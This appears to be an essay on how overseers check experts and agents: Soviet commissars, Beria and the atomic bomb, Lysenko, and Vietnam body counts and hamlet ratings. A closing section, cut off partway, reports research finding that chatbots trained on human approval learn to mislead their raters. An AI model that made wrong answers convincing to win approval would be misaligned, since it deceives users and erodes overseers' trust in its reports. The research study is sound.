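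The opposite arrangement, power without responsibility, was also dangerous. In the spring of 1942 Lev Mekhlis, the head of the army's political administration, was Stalin's representative in the Crimea. He repeatedly overrode the general in command and packed the troops close to the front line, with little prepared defence behind them. The Germans broke through in May, and the Soviet side lost well over 100,000 men. When Mekhlis complained to Moscow about the general, Stalin rebuked Mekhlis for posing as an outside observer with no responsibility for the front, and later demoted him.

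### Did the commissars change sides?

A monitor who lives with the people he watches, and depends on them for his own success, may stop reporting their faults. Colton (1979), in *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority*, argues that the army's party organs came to have few of the qualities of an effective means of control, and that commissars and their successors acted as the commanders' allies. He thinks the army still obeyed the party because their interests overlapped. He contrasts this with the usual picture of the two as rival institutions, which is close to Kolkowicz's view.

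*Political Control of the Soviet Armed Forces* (1980), a CIA review of the same system, partly supports Colton. It acknowledges friction between commanders and political officers but judges that mutual dependence had apparently eased it. However, the CIA was describing a peacetime army in which political officers were the commanders' deputies. A commissar in 1918 was watching an officer who might actually defect, so he had more to report and more to fear from staying silent.

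If a commissar sent no complaints, the party leadership could not easily tell whether his commander was loyal or he was covering for a bad one. His signature was evidence of the commander's loyalty only if he would have refused to sign for a traitor. Goldman makes the same point about second opinions.

The party had other ways to oversee officers besides commissars. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four sources of authority in each unit: the chain of command, the political organisations, the local party and the secret police. The secret police were independent of the officers they watched, since officers did not control them and they had little stake in a commander's success. But they could win favour by reporting enemies, even where none existed.

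In June 1937 a closed court sentenced Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the army's leading strategist, and seven other senior officers to death for a "military-fascist plot" that the police had fabricated with forced confessions. The political monitors also came under suspicion. Yan Gamarnik, the head of the army's political administration, had shot himself on 31 May. Over two years more than 30,000 army leaders lost their posts, and soldiers and junior officers sent in thousands of denunciations. Many historians have seen the purge as Stalin removing possible rivals. Whitewood argues that Stalin really believed spies had infiltrated the army and acted reluctantly, from weakness. If so, the reports he received independently of the officers had misled him badly, and no battlefield result could have shown him that an officer was innocent.

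### Why a ruler may prefer the less able

A ruler who fears betrayal can set a monitor over a capable officer or appoint a less capable one. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2011) study the second option in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, which Gehlbach, a political scientist, credits as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In their model, a competent agent is better informed about which plots against the ruler would succeed. This knowledge makes him useful to the ruler, but it also helps him judge when he would gain from betrayal.

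With invented numbers, suppose that three plots in ten would succeed. An agent who joins a successful plot gains 10, one who joins a failed plot loses 10, and one who stays loyal gains nothing. If he cannot tell strong plots from weak ones, he can expect this from joining:

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4

He therefore stays loyal, while an agent who can tell them apart joins the three that will succeed. The ruler may then prefer the loyal man and put up with worse service. A more vulnerable ruler will give up more competence.

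The model assumes that the ruler cannot ensure loyalty through rewards or threats, because he cannot commit himself to giving a promised reward and can punish a traitor only if he survives the plot. It also assumes that people who are better at serving a ruler are better at judging his enemies, which is plausible for a security chief but less so for an artillery officer. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists calls it a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise estimates or forecasts.

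The Bolsheviks were extremely insecure in 1918, yet they hired able strangers as Red Army officers because the alternative was probably defeat. This is hard to square with the idea that insecure rulers put loyalty before competence. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) treats loyalty as something the subordinate chooses, which is closer to the Bolsheviks' problem. A Tsarist officer could defect to the Whites, and the threat to his family gave him a reason not to.

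The purge of 1937 looks like a better match, since Stalin killed some of his best commanders when he felt vulnerable. But the arrests and dismissals reached far below the few officers who could have brought him down, so the model explains at most the top of the purge. (With his scientists, Stalin sometimes put up with doubtful loyalty when he needed the skill.)

### Armies under heavier and lighter control

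The Red Army's record does not show how much dual command hurt its performance in battle. It won the civil war under dual command and did badly in Finland under the same system. The disasters of June 1941 began under single command, as did the Stalingrad counter-offensive of November 1942. Too much else changed between these campaigns to isolate the effect of the commissars.

Talmadge (2015) makes a better comparison in *The Dictator's Army*, using North and South Vietnam, Iraq and Iran. She looks at how an army promotes officers, how it trains, who makes decisions and how information moves. A ruler worried about a coup tends to promote for loyalty, restrict realistic training, keep decisions at the top and discourage officers from talking to one another. Each of these measures makes a coup harder to organise but also makes it harder for the army to fight.

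The most useful comparisons are within a single army. South Vietnam's 1st Division, stationed far from the coup politics of Saigon, fought much better than most of the country's other units. Saddam Hussein kept his officers under tight control for the first years of Iraq's war with Iran. After Iran captured the al-Faw peninsula in 1986, he gave selected units better training and let their commanders make more of their own decisions, and in April 1988 those units retook the peninsula in under two days. Iraq also had more equipment by then and used chemical weapons, so the change in control does not fully explain the victory.

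North Vietnam's army had political officers throughout and still fought well, so commissars do not by themselves make an army fight badly. Talmadge argues that the party had little fear of a coup, so it could let its officers train hard, share information and use their judgement while the political officers watched.

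## Stalin's government and its scientists: the atomic bomb and Lysenko's biology

Stalin's government successfully tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. A year earlier it had let Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the gene, suppress genetics across the country and replace it with worthless theories of his own. The same few men oversaw both fields without being able to judge the science in either. Stalin had studied in a seminary, and Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the bomb project, had trained in construction at a technical school.

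### How Beria checked the physicists

Late in 1945 the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, who sat on the committee in charge of the bomb, wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but could not read the score. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, 2018), the historian David Holloway, who interviewed several of the project's scientists, describes how Beria managed the project without understanding the science.

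Beria distrusted both of his sources of information, spies and scientists. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a British committee's report, which found that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. Beria suspected a trap because the material was so good. The government did nothing with the report for about a year, though the German advance on Moscow was probably enough to explain the delay. Late in 1942 the government was putting Igor Kurchatov in charge of a small uranium project, and he read the report. He wrote that it was clearly the work of very good physicists and that a bomb was more feasible than his colleagues had thought.

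Beria could now check his agents' reports and his physicists' work against each other. The agents were an independent source, since Soviet physicists had no control over what came from Britain and later from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. But Beria needed a physicist to read the material, and Kurchatov, who read it, could tell almost nobody what it contained. Instead, he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and his colleagues then did their own experiments (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). They credited him with remarkable intuition or supposed that another secret group was working on the same problem.

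The secrecy was meant to protect the agents, but it also made the check more reliable, because a laboratory that measured a property of plutonium without having seen the American figure gave an independent second opinion. The check was much weaker for Kurchatov and for Yuli Khariton, the bomb's chief designer. Both had seen some of the intelligence, so Beria had to take more on trust from them. He also kept a representative in each nuclear plant. One of these representatives told Khariton at a banquet that he received a great many letters about him and believed none of them.

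Beria also questioned the scientists himself. When Kurchatov started up the first experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria asked whether that was all. He asked to go closer, and according to PBS he became more suspicious when Kurchatov said it was too dangerous. At the plutonium plant, he asked how he could be sure that the metal in front of him was plutonium. The physicist Anatoly Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was. Beria replied that someone could have heated it. Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see that it did not cool down, but Beria walked off. Goldman would call the metal's lasting warmth exoteric evidence, because a layperson could check it. It would have ruled out heated iron, but not some other radioactive metal.

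Mikhail Meshcheryakov, one of two Soviet observers at the American tests of 1946, watched the Soviet bomb test from some kilometres away. Shortly after the explosion, Beria drove up and asked him whether it had looked like the American ones.

The builders could not have faked an explosion equal to about 20,000 tonnes of TNT, though they could have misreported a measurement. (A machine-checked proof is hard to fake in a somewhat similar way.) The US Naval Research Laboratory, which no Soviet scientist could influence, also detected the test. The Soviet government announced nothing, but President Truman made the test public three weeks later (Holloway, *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, 1996).

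The coming test probably also made earlier reports more honest, since a physicist who falsely claimed success would soon be found out. Honest reports could still be wrong, however. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin that they would miss the date. Beria could see that the project was late, but without knowing physics he could not easily tell whether anyone was to blame.

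### When the stolen design was wrong

The intelligence was only as good a check as the American work it described. In 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, sent Moscow the early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and the government assigned two groups to study the problem. The intelligence went to Yakov Zeldovich's group but not to Igor Tamm's, which included the young Andrei Sakharov.

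Soviet physicists worked until early 1954 on the American design, which they called the "tube", but it was a dead end. Sakharov's own design, the "layer cake", had exploded in August 1953 with a force of about 400,000 tonnes of TNT. The American physicist Hans Bethe had argued in 1952 that anyone who followed Fuchs's information would fail as the Americans had.

If Beria had shown both groups the papers and rewarded them for agreeing with the Americans, he might well have had two groups working on the tube. The group that had not seen the papers gave him some protection against a mistake in the intelligence. He may not have planned this, since he kept the papers from as many people as he could.

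### What the method cost

Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. A Soviet design tested in 1951 weighed much less and was about twice as powerful. An overseer who cannot judge an original design has good reason to prefer a copy of one that has worked, even if the original is better. Distrust also slowed the work. The Carnegie Corporation cites a KGB officer who blamed Beria's doubts for the leaders' lack of urgency in 1945, when the Americans were about to test their bomb. Physicists also spent months working out what Kurchatov already had in his desk.

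The scientists worked in fear. They told one another that Beria had drawn up a list of who would be shot and who would be imprisoned if the test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but he thinks the scientists were right that their fate depended on the result.

People outside the laboratories suffered far more. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Kirkus's review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* mentions hundreds of thousands of prisoners and an appalling safety record. The plutonium plant in the Urals poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. Beria could see whether the bomb worked, but because none of this harm affected the test result, he had little reason to find out what making the bomb did to the workers.

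### Did the bomb save physics?

In early 1949 Soviet physicists were preparing a meeting that might have done to their field what Lysenko had done to biology, but it never took place. It was planned for 21 March, with 600 participants expected. Over three months an organising committee rehearsed speeches accusing well-known physicists of servility to the West and of "idealism", the heretical view that reality depends on the mind. Critics had long accused quantum mechanics and relativity of idealism.

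In the usual explanation, Kurchatov warned Beria that the bomb depended on both theories, and Beria or Stalin called the meeting off. According to The Independent's *Obituary* of Khariton, the physicist Lev Landau joked that the survival of Soviet physics was the first successful case of nuclear deterrence. Kowalski posted one version of the story of Kurchatov's warning on a physics mailing list. It came from the physicist Eduard Kruglyakov, who had heard it from Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's deputy. The conversation was private, and this account of it had passed through several people.

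Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, found no document to support it. The party's Secretariat postponed the meeting on 9 April without setting a new date, after an official advised a delay because the organisers had prepared it badly. Kojevnikov found no sign that Beria or Stalin took part. He suspects that Sergei Vavilov, the physicist who headed the Academy of Sciences, quietly helped bring the postponement about. He also thinks the danger was smaller than the legend suggests. The quarrel was mainly between physicists at Moscow University and those at the academy, and the draft resolution would have changed who ran the field without banning any theory.

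Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues instead that physicists used the bomb effectively to protect their science throughout the 1940s and 1950s. Kojevnikov's search of the archives doesn't rule this out, because a word from Kurchatov to Beria might not have left a record. Kojevnikov's own account of the manoeuvre is also partly inference. He points out that Kurchatov had not yet proved he could build a bomb. That is a reason to doubt Kurchatov's influence, but it may also have made Beria wary of upsetting him five months before the test.

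There is better evidence that working on the bomb protected particular people. The organising committee's critics left people working on the bomb alone. When party inspectors targeted Lev Altshuler, a weapons physicist who had openly defended genetics, Khariton told Beria that he needed Altshuler. Beria asked whether he really did, and Altshuler stayed. This account comes from Khariton himself.

### Lysenko's promises

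Breeding a new variety of wheat usually took ten years or more. In 1931 the government demanded new varieties in four or five years, and Lysenko promised them in two and a half. He had become known for vernalisation, the moistening and chilling of seed before sowing so that the crop would ripen sooner. He also claimed to have turned winter wheat into spring wheat. *Lysenkoism in Biology* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History) explains that leaders desperate for food welcomed such claims and liked his plain, "proletarian" way of speaking.

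Lysenko tested vernalisation largely by sending questionnaires to collective farms. A farm chairman who filled one in knew which answer his superiors wanted. Even if everyone who replied was honest, the results could mislead. Suppose the treatment does nothing, and by chance 50 farms harvest 10% more from the treated field and 50 harvest 10% less. If 40 of the lucky farms reply and only 15 of the unlucky ones do, the replies show an average gain of about 4.5%.

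A controlled trial avoids this problem but needs patience. Suppose that the treatment really adds 5%, and that soil and luck make the difference between two neighbouring fields vary with a standard deviation of 20%. The average of n comparisons then has a standard error of 20/√n. For the gain to be twice that error:

20/√n = 2.5, so n = 64

Those comparisons would also have to cover several seasons, since a treatment that helps in a dry spring may do harm in a wet one. The plant breeder Pyotr Konstantinov ran trials at many stations over five years and found almost no average gain. By the time he published them, in the mid-1930s, Lysenko had moved on to new promises. *The consequences of political dictatorship for Russian science* (Soyfer, 2001) says that Lysenko also falsified results, and that the leaders still thought highly of him even though his methods did not help agriculture.

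Stalin's government had heard the objections to Lysenko. At a conference in 1939, 53 scientists presented their positions, and the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, Sergei's brother, was Lysenko's main opponent. Police arrested Nikolai Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. Geneticists still wrote to the party's Central Committee after the war. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, a chemist who headed the party's science section, publicly criticised Lysenko.

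Zhdanov, an official with scientific training, told Stalin that Lysenko was wrong. Lysenko complained to Stalin in a letter, Stalin took his side, and Zhdanov had to recant. Lysenko then prepared a session of the agricultural academy, of which he was president, and kept the plans so quiet that most of his critics did not attend. Kojevnikov compares the session to a party congress, after which the losing side had to stop arguing. During the session, Lysenko revealed that the Central Committee had endorsed his theory, as Time's *Dear Teacher* reported that year.

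Stalin had read the speech beforehand. According to Medvedev's *Stalin och Lysenko* (2003), the draft reached Stalin's dacha on 23 July 1948, and Lysenko went to the Kremlin for Stalin's approval on 27 July, four days before the session opened. Stalin cut much of Lysenko's talk of "bourgeois" biology. Beside a claim that every science has a class character he wrote, "Ha-ha-ha!!! And what about mathematics?" This was a fair objection that required no knowledge of biology. Like a commissar reading an order, Stalin corrected the politics. His changes improved the argument but did not test whether Lysenko's wheat yielded more.

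### Why the bomb was easier to judge

Stalin's government could tell from one explosion whether the bomb worked, though it had to wait until four years after Hiroshima. Wheat gave a result every summer, but a single harvest settled almost nothing about vernalisation. Lysenko could blame a poor yield on the weather or on careless farmers, and he could start on another crop before anyone had enough seasons of evidence.

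The two cases differed in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show how much the clear result mattered. Stalin told Kurchatov in January 1946 to spare no expense, while Lysenko was attractive partly because his methods were cheap. Hiroshima had also proved that a bomb was possible, but there was no such proof for what Lysenko promised about wheat. By 1948, though, American farmers were growing hybrid maize across most of the Corn Belt, and its breeders had used the genetics that Lysenko called false. Soviet leaders could have treated those harvests as independent evidence, but they chose not to.

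Stalin also had a view of heredity close to Lysenko's. In 1906 he had written approvingly of the idea that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life. A biologist could therefore please him by agreeing, as subordinates do in Prendergast's model, but he had no known opinion about the critical mass of plutonium for physicists to agree with. Marxist ideology explains less than one might expect, because critics accused physicists of idealism too, and in 1950 Stalin personally rejected a home-grown, anti-Western doctrine in linguistics and restored the traditional, international one.

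The hydrogen bomb allows a closer comparison, because the groups working on its two designs, the layer cake and the tube, had the same overseers, priority and money. The layer cake was tested in 1953, but the tube was never tested, and able physicists worked on it by calculation for about six years after Fuchs's report. This fits the idea that specialists can go wrong for longer when they get no clear result, although the tube may have been a harder problem.

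They gave it up when they saw it was leading nowhere, and nobody had forbidden them to say so. After 1948, biologists were not free to say this about Lysenko's theories. He kept his hold on the field until Khrushchev fell in October 1964. The next year, a commission from the Academy of Sciences went through the records at his experimental farm and found that his celebrated cattle-breeding methods did not work.

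## Body counts and hamlet ratings in the Vietnam War

The war in South Vietnam mostly had no front line that civilians could follow on a map, as they can in most wars. American troops, who arrived in large numbers from 1965, might clear a valley and leave, and the communist insurgents, the Viet Cong, would return. Many insurgents were part-time fighters who lived at home and looked like their neighbours. Holding ground was therefore a poor measure of success, as Daddis (2011) explains in *No Sure Victory*.

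Officials in Washington wanted a measure of progress to replace the map, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary until early 1968, favoured statistics. He had used them to run Ford, and he filled his department with analysts who shared his approach. The military command in Saigon eventually collected more than 180 measures, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. The officials in Washington had an information gap, because they could not see what was happening in some 12,000 hamlets. They also had an expertise gap, which many of their officers shared, because it was unclear which visible facts meant that the South Vietnamese government was winning.

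### Counting the dead

American commanders hoped to reach a "crossover point", when the Viet Cong would lose more people to death and defection than they recruited. After a fight, the platoon or company that had done the fighting counted the enemy dead, and its report went up through battalion, brigade and division to Saigon. Usually nobody outside that chain saw the battlefield. Soldiers who could not search it safely had to guess, and two units, or a unit and the aircraft supporting it, could claim the same dead.

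An officer typically commanded a battalion for only about six months, and his chances of promotion depended heavily on his superior's report on that period. His superior could use the body count to compare him with neighbouring commanders. Some commanders ranked their units by body count and rewarded high scores with leave. An officer could raise his score by killing more insurgents, inventing deaths, or counting dead civilians as insurgents. The rules of engagement made it easy to count civilians this way. Troops could attack a village without warning if any fire came from near it, and they could shoot anyone in "free-fire zones".

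From December 1968 to May 1969 the 9th Infantry Division, whose commander pressed his officers hard for kills, fought an operation in the Mekong Delta called Speedy Express. The division reported 10,899 enemy dead but only 748 captured weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. Insurgents tried to carry off the weapons of their dead, and some had none, which could explain a low ratio in a single fight but can hardly explain one over six months. The army's inspector general later judged that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead may have been civilians. In 1970 the army's general counsel had examined the accusation that the body count led troops to break the rules of engagement, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in it.

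In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired general who became a political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held command in Vietnam, and about 64% replied. Of these, 61% said the body count was often inflated, and only 2% thought it a valid way to measure progress. Nineteen percent said the whole chain of command had carefully followed the rules of engagement before the My Lai massacre became public, and 15% said commanders had not particularly considered them day to day. The generals answered after American troops had left, when it was easier to disown the figures, and about a third of those asked did not reply. But many who replied had passed these counts upwards themselves.

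Daddis (2009), in *A Problem of Metrics*, disputes the common claim that the army judged the whole war by the body count, pointing to the vast number of other reports the command produced. War on the Rocks, drawing on his work, adds that General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces until 1968, was cautious about the count's accuracy, and that the worst inaccuracies arose in the field. Despite Westmoreland's caution, a battalion commander had reason to inflate his count if he thought his division commander would compare it with other battalions' counts.

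### Fixing the enemy's strength in advance

The command also needed to know the enemy's size to judge whether the crossover point was near. In 1966 Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, read captured documents that put the number of guerrillas and militia in Binh Dinh province at about 50,000. The official estimate, called the "order of battle", listed 4,500. Adams concluded that the true national total might be nearly twice the official figure, which was then a little under 300,000.

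Much of the difference came from part-time village militia, whom the command wanted to leave out. In August 1967 General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, cabled Washington that counting them would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. The command had been telling the press 299,000, and Abrams warned that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion. The next month the head of the CIA's delegation in Saigon reported that the command's officers seemed to be under orders to keep the total below 300,000.

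Under a ceiling like that, one estimate decides the next. If the officers had accepted, say, 120,000 regular troops, 40,000 support troops and 80,000 political organisers, they had room for 60,000 guerrillas:

300,000 − 120,000 − 40,000 − 80,000 = 60,000

If a new document then showed 90,000 guerrillas, they would have to either reject it or lower their count in another category by 30,000. The CIA gave way in September. The estimate sent to the president in November put the enemy's military force at 223,000 to 248,000, listed the political organisers separately and gave no number for the militia. At the end of January 1968, the Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese army attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet Offensive.

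The command had an arguable case for leaving the militia out of its count of enemy forces. Many were old men, women or teenagers with few weapons, the evidence for their numbers was thin, and Adams was extrapolating from a few provinces. Adams replied that they laid many of the mines and traps that were wounding American soldiers. Whoever was right, Abrams's cable cited press reaction as a reason for choosing a definition, and that had no bearing on how many militia there were. Leaving them out also made calculations of attrition unreliable, because the body count could still include dead militiamen, and the command might then subtract them from a total that had never included them.

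In 1982 a CBS documentary accused Westmoreland's command of conspiring to hide the true figures. Westmoreland sued for libel but dropped the case in 1985 before the jury reached a verdict, so no court decided whether there had been a conspiracy.

### Rewarding only the part that can be measured

Even an accurate body count could have done harm. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in "Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses" (1991). In their model, an agent has several tasks that compete for his attention, and his employer can measure some better than others. If the employer raises the reward for a measured task, the agent shifts effort to it from the unmeasured ones.

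Suppose a battalion commander works 10 hours a day, h of them hunting insurgents and p protecting villagers. Neither is much use without the other, so the value of his day is h × p. With no reward for either, he doesn't mind how he divides his time and follows his orders, which are to spend 5 hours on each:

5 × 5 = 25

His superiors then begin to promote officers for kills, which depend only on h. He switches to 8 hours of hunting and 2 of protection. Kills rise by 60%, but the value of his day falls:

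8 × 2 = 16

If ambition makes him work 12 hours and he spends the extra 2 on hunting, the value is still only 20.

Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a flat salary can be better than a strong reward, even when the measure of one task is accurate. An employer can also give the measurable work to one person and the rest to another. The case for a flat salary depends on the tasks competing for the agent's effort, and on the agent doing some work without a reward. If killing insurgents had automatically made villagers safer, rewarding kills would have helped with both tasks. As I have used it here, the model covers only neglect. Including lying would mean treating embellishment of the report as a third task, which takes little time and raises the measured score.

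Many army commanders thought that firepower brought security. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, tested this by comparing neighbouring hamlets on either side of the boundary between two military regions. The army ran the war in the southern region and preferred to measure bodies, days of large operations, ammunition used and the ratio of enemy to American deaths. In the northern region, the marines put small units into villages, trained local militia and built schools and clinics, and their measures were based on that work. Hamlets on the marines' side suffered fewer attacks, and people there thought better of the Americans and of their own government. The two services differed in more than their measures, so the comparison shows at most that the army's overall approach did worse.

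### Grading 12,000 hamlets

Washington tried to measure security and development as well as deaths. The Hamlet Evaluation System became the official measure in January 1967. Hamlets were small settlements, about five to a village. According to the *List of Scanned Documentation* (2023) from NARA, the US National Archives, the American adviser in each district graded hamlets each month on 18 indicators. Nine concerned security, such as guerrilla units, attacks and local defences, and nine concerned development, such as schooling, medical care and public works. The adviser also recorded how confident he was. He did not grade hamlets under Viet Cong control but listed them as such.

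NARA's record counts for 1967 work out to about 12,400 hamlets and 249 districts a month, or some 50 hamlets and 900 grades for each adviser. To see every hamlet each month, an adviser would have had to visit about two every working day on top of his other duties. Most advisers stayed a year and needed an interpreter, so they relied heavily on the South Vietnamese district chief, who was not an independent source because the grades reflected his own work.

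Each A counted for 5 points and each E for 1. The computer added up the 18 scores and turned the total into a letter, with 45 to 62 points making a C. The command's own manual gives the example of a hamlet with three As, four Bs and two Cs for security, and two Cs, four Ds and three Es for development:

| | Security points | Development points | Total | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manual's example | 37 | 17 | 54 | C |
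| The same grades swapped | 17 | 37 | 54 | C |

The command classed A, B and C hamlets as "relatively secure". The hamlet in the second row averages 1.9 points for security, which is a D. In a typical D hamlet, insurgents were active at night and still collected taxes. This hamlet still counts as relatively secure because it has a good school and a clinic. The monthly reports also gave the security grade separately, but anyone who used only the overall letter would miss it.

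The Simulmatics Corporation, a contractor, compared the advisers' reports for April 1967 with the views of villagers, hamlet chiefs and its own teams. It found that advisers did not share a standard, so one could rate a hamlet B when another would rate it C. An adviser whose superiors expected progress also had a reason to tell them what they wanted to hear by raising a doubtful C to a B.

### The revision of 1970

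Under the revised system, advisers reported facts instead of grades. They answered 169 questions on security, politics and the economy, such as whether any households in the hamlet had the use of a motor vehicle. A computer then worked out the grade, using the same rules for the whole country.

The program did this with Bayes' rule. It grouped most of the questions under 19 topics, and for each topic it started by treating the five grades as equally likely. For each possible answer, it had a table of that answer's probability in a hamlet of each grade. Here is an example of a topic with two questions, using invented probabilities. The adviser reports that there were no attacks this month and that the Viet Cong collected no taxes.

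| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "no attacks" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Chance of "no taxes" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the grade after both answers | 0.648 | 0.288 | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

To get the last row, the program multiplies the two chances in each column and divides by the sum of all five products. It then averages the points for the grades, weighted by these probabilities:

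5 × 0.648 + 4 × 0.288 + 3 × 0.048 + 2 × 0.012 + 1 × 0.004 = 4.56

This rounds to 5, an A. The program combined the rounded scores for the 19 topics, two or three at a time, until it had one grade for the hamlet. When it combined two scores, it averaged them and rounded down, so an A and a B made a B.

The designers got the probabilities by sending a questionnaire to military officers. On the topic that Dell and Querubin describe, the officers' answers varied widely. The designers dropped those furthest from the average and took the mean of the rest. Small differences in the probabilities could change a hamlet's rating. In the table above, if the chance of "no taxes" in an A hamlet is 0.7 instead of 0.9, the same two answers produce a score of 4.49, and the hamlet gets a B.

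The revision made the grades comparable by moving the judgement from hundreds of advisers, each with his own standard, to one set of tables that applied everywhere. An adviser no longer chose the grade, so he also found it harder to steer a hamlet towards a particular one. But he still got many of his facts from the same district chief.

### Bombing by the rounded grade

Planners saw only the final letter, which was one factor in their weekly bombing plans. A hamlet that scored 4.49 on one topic could therefore be rated B and face more bombing than an almost identical hamlet that scored 4.5 and was rated A. Dell and Querubin used this rounding to find out what effects the bombing had.

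The air force bombed places where the insurgency was already growing, so simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets would mislead. Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by comparing hamlets just above and just below a rounding threshold, the same regression discontinuity design that Kung used for Chinese officials. This required the unrounded scores, which no longer existed because the computer had never printed them. Dell and Querubin found the probability tables among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington and recovered the advisers' answers from computer tapes, which had survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM. With both, they could recalculate every score.

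Hamlets just below a threshold were more likely to be bombed in the next quarter. Compared with no bombing, an average amount over the period had these effects:

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation was active | +25 |
| Viet Cong attacked local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| Local government collected taxes | −25 |
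| Children had access to a primary school | −16 |
| People took part in non-communist organisations | −13 |

Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made further bombing more likely. A planner watching the grades would have seen hamlets that kept getting worse and seemed to need more bombing.

Two facts support the method. Hamlets on either side of a threshold had been similar before the grading, and the letter grades had no effect during a trial in 1969, when the computer worked them out but nobody circulated them. Some of the outcomes come from the advisers' own answers, which the bombing could have affected, though army records and opinion surveys show a similar pattern. The results apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of their grade, not to places they would have attacked anyway because they knew of an important target.

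### Were the ratings any good?

The soldier and memoirist David Donovan, who watched advisers fill in the forms, wrote that they were overworked, left the job to subordinates and raised the answers over time to suggest progress. Dell and Querubin accept that haste was probably common but doubt that advisers generally inflated the scores, since those in their sample tended to get worse. The older ratings also showed security getting worse after the Tet Offensive, when the share of people in relatively secure hamlets fell to 60%, from about 67% in December 1967.

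Scholars still use the hamlet ratings. In *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, Kalyvas and Kocher (2009) combined them with records of killings to test a theory of violence in civil wars. As the theory predicted, the insurgents killed selected individuals mainly in places they dominated but did not fully control. This pattern would be hard to explain if the ratings had been entirely made up.

The ratings may still not have been good enough for Washington. If every adviser had raised every hamlet by half a grade, a scholar could tell safer hamlets from more dangerous ones, but the national share of "relatively secure" people, which Washington cared a great deal about, would have been too high. Daddis, whom Dell and Querubin cite, sees the advisers' effort as less of a problem than officials' readiness to rely on summary figures without asking what they implied about policy. Connable (2012),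 in *Embracing the Fog of War*, a RAND study of Vietnam and Afghanistan, finds similar weaknesses in centralised, quantitative assessment and proposes "contextual assessment" as an alternative.

From March 1970 the Americans and South Vietnamese also ran an opinion survey. Each month, Vietnamese interviewers questioned 15 people in each of six randomly chosen hamlets per province. This was closer to an independent source, because the district advisers neither chose the hamlets nor wrote down the answers. But the survey began three years after the grades did, and people in a war zone had good reason to be careful about what they told a stranger.

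### False reports in a peacetime army

The pressure of war may not fully explain the false body counts. In 2015 *Lying to Ourselves*, by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, two retired officers at the US Army War College, described routine false reporting in a professional army that was by then mostly at peace. Wong and Gerras held interviews and group discussions with officers from captain to colonel, at army posts and in the Pentagon. Many officers first insisted that they did not lie, but then described signing off training that soldiers had not done, or filling in forms with whatever answer the system would accept. They had milder words for this, such as "checking the box".

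These officers faced more requirements than anyone could meet, whereas battalion commanders in Vietnam had competed for the highest body count. An earlier study by Wong found that the army required 297 days of training a year from each company, which had only 256 days available. Even a diligent captain had to leave out 41 days. If his superiors would not accept a report that said so, he had to send them a false one. They were seldom deceived, because many of them had sent similar reports as captains. Wong and Gerras recommended that the army cut its requirements and let officers admit when they had not met one.

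Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample or check reports against what units had done. Their interviews show that officers of several ranks and in different places were familiar with the practice, but not how often it happened or whether it spread from paperwork that everyone thought pointless to reports that mattered in combat. A captain who signs off an online course that his soldiers never took may still report their ammunition accurately.

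## Chatbots trained on the approval of human raters

When pressed, the officers Wong and Gerras interviewed acknowledged that some of their reports were false. But an AI system can come to mislead its overseers without anyone intending it. Human raters approve some wrong answers, so training a chatbot on their approval (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) also rewards whatever made those answers convincing.

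*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens to real people. In most earlier experiments, either the models exploited crude automatic scores with output that any reader would reject, or the researchers deliberately prompted or trained them to misbehave. Wen and colleagues did not deliberately induce misbehavior, and they describe their work as the first systematic study of the effect.

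### Models, tasks and raters

They trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). One, a version of Llama 2, answered questions about long passages from a collection called QuALITY. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The other model, DeepSeek-Coder, wrote programs to solve algorithmic puzzles from a collection called APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the puzzle, 34 on average.

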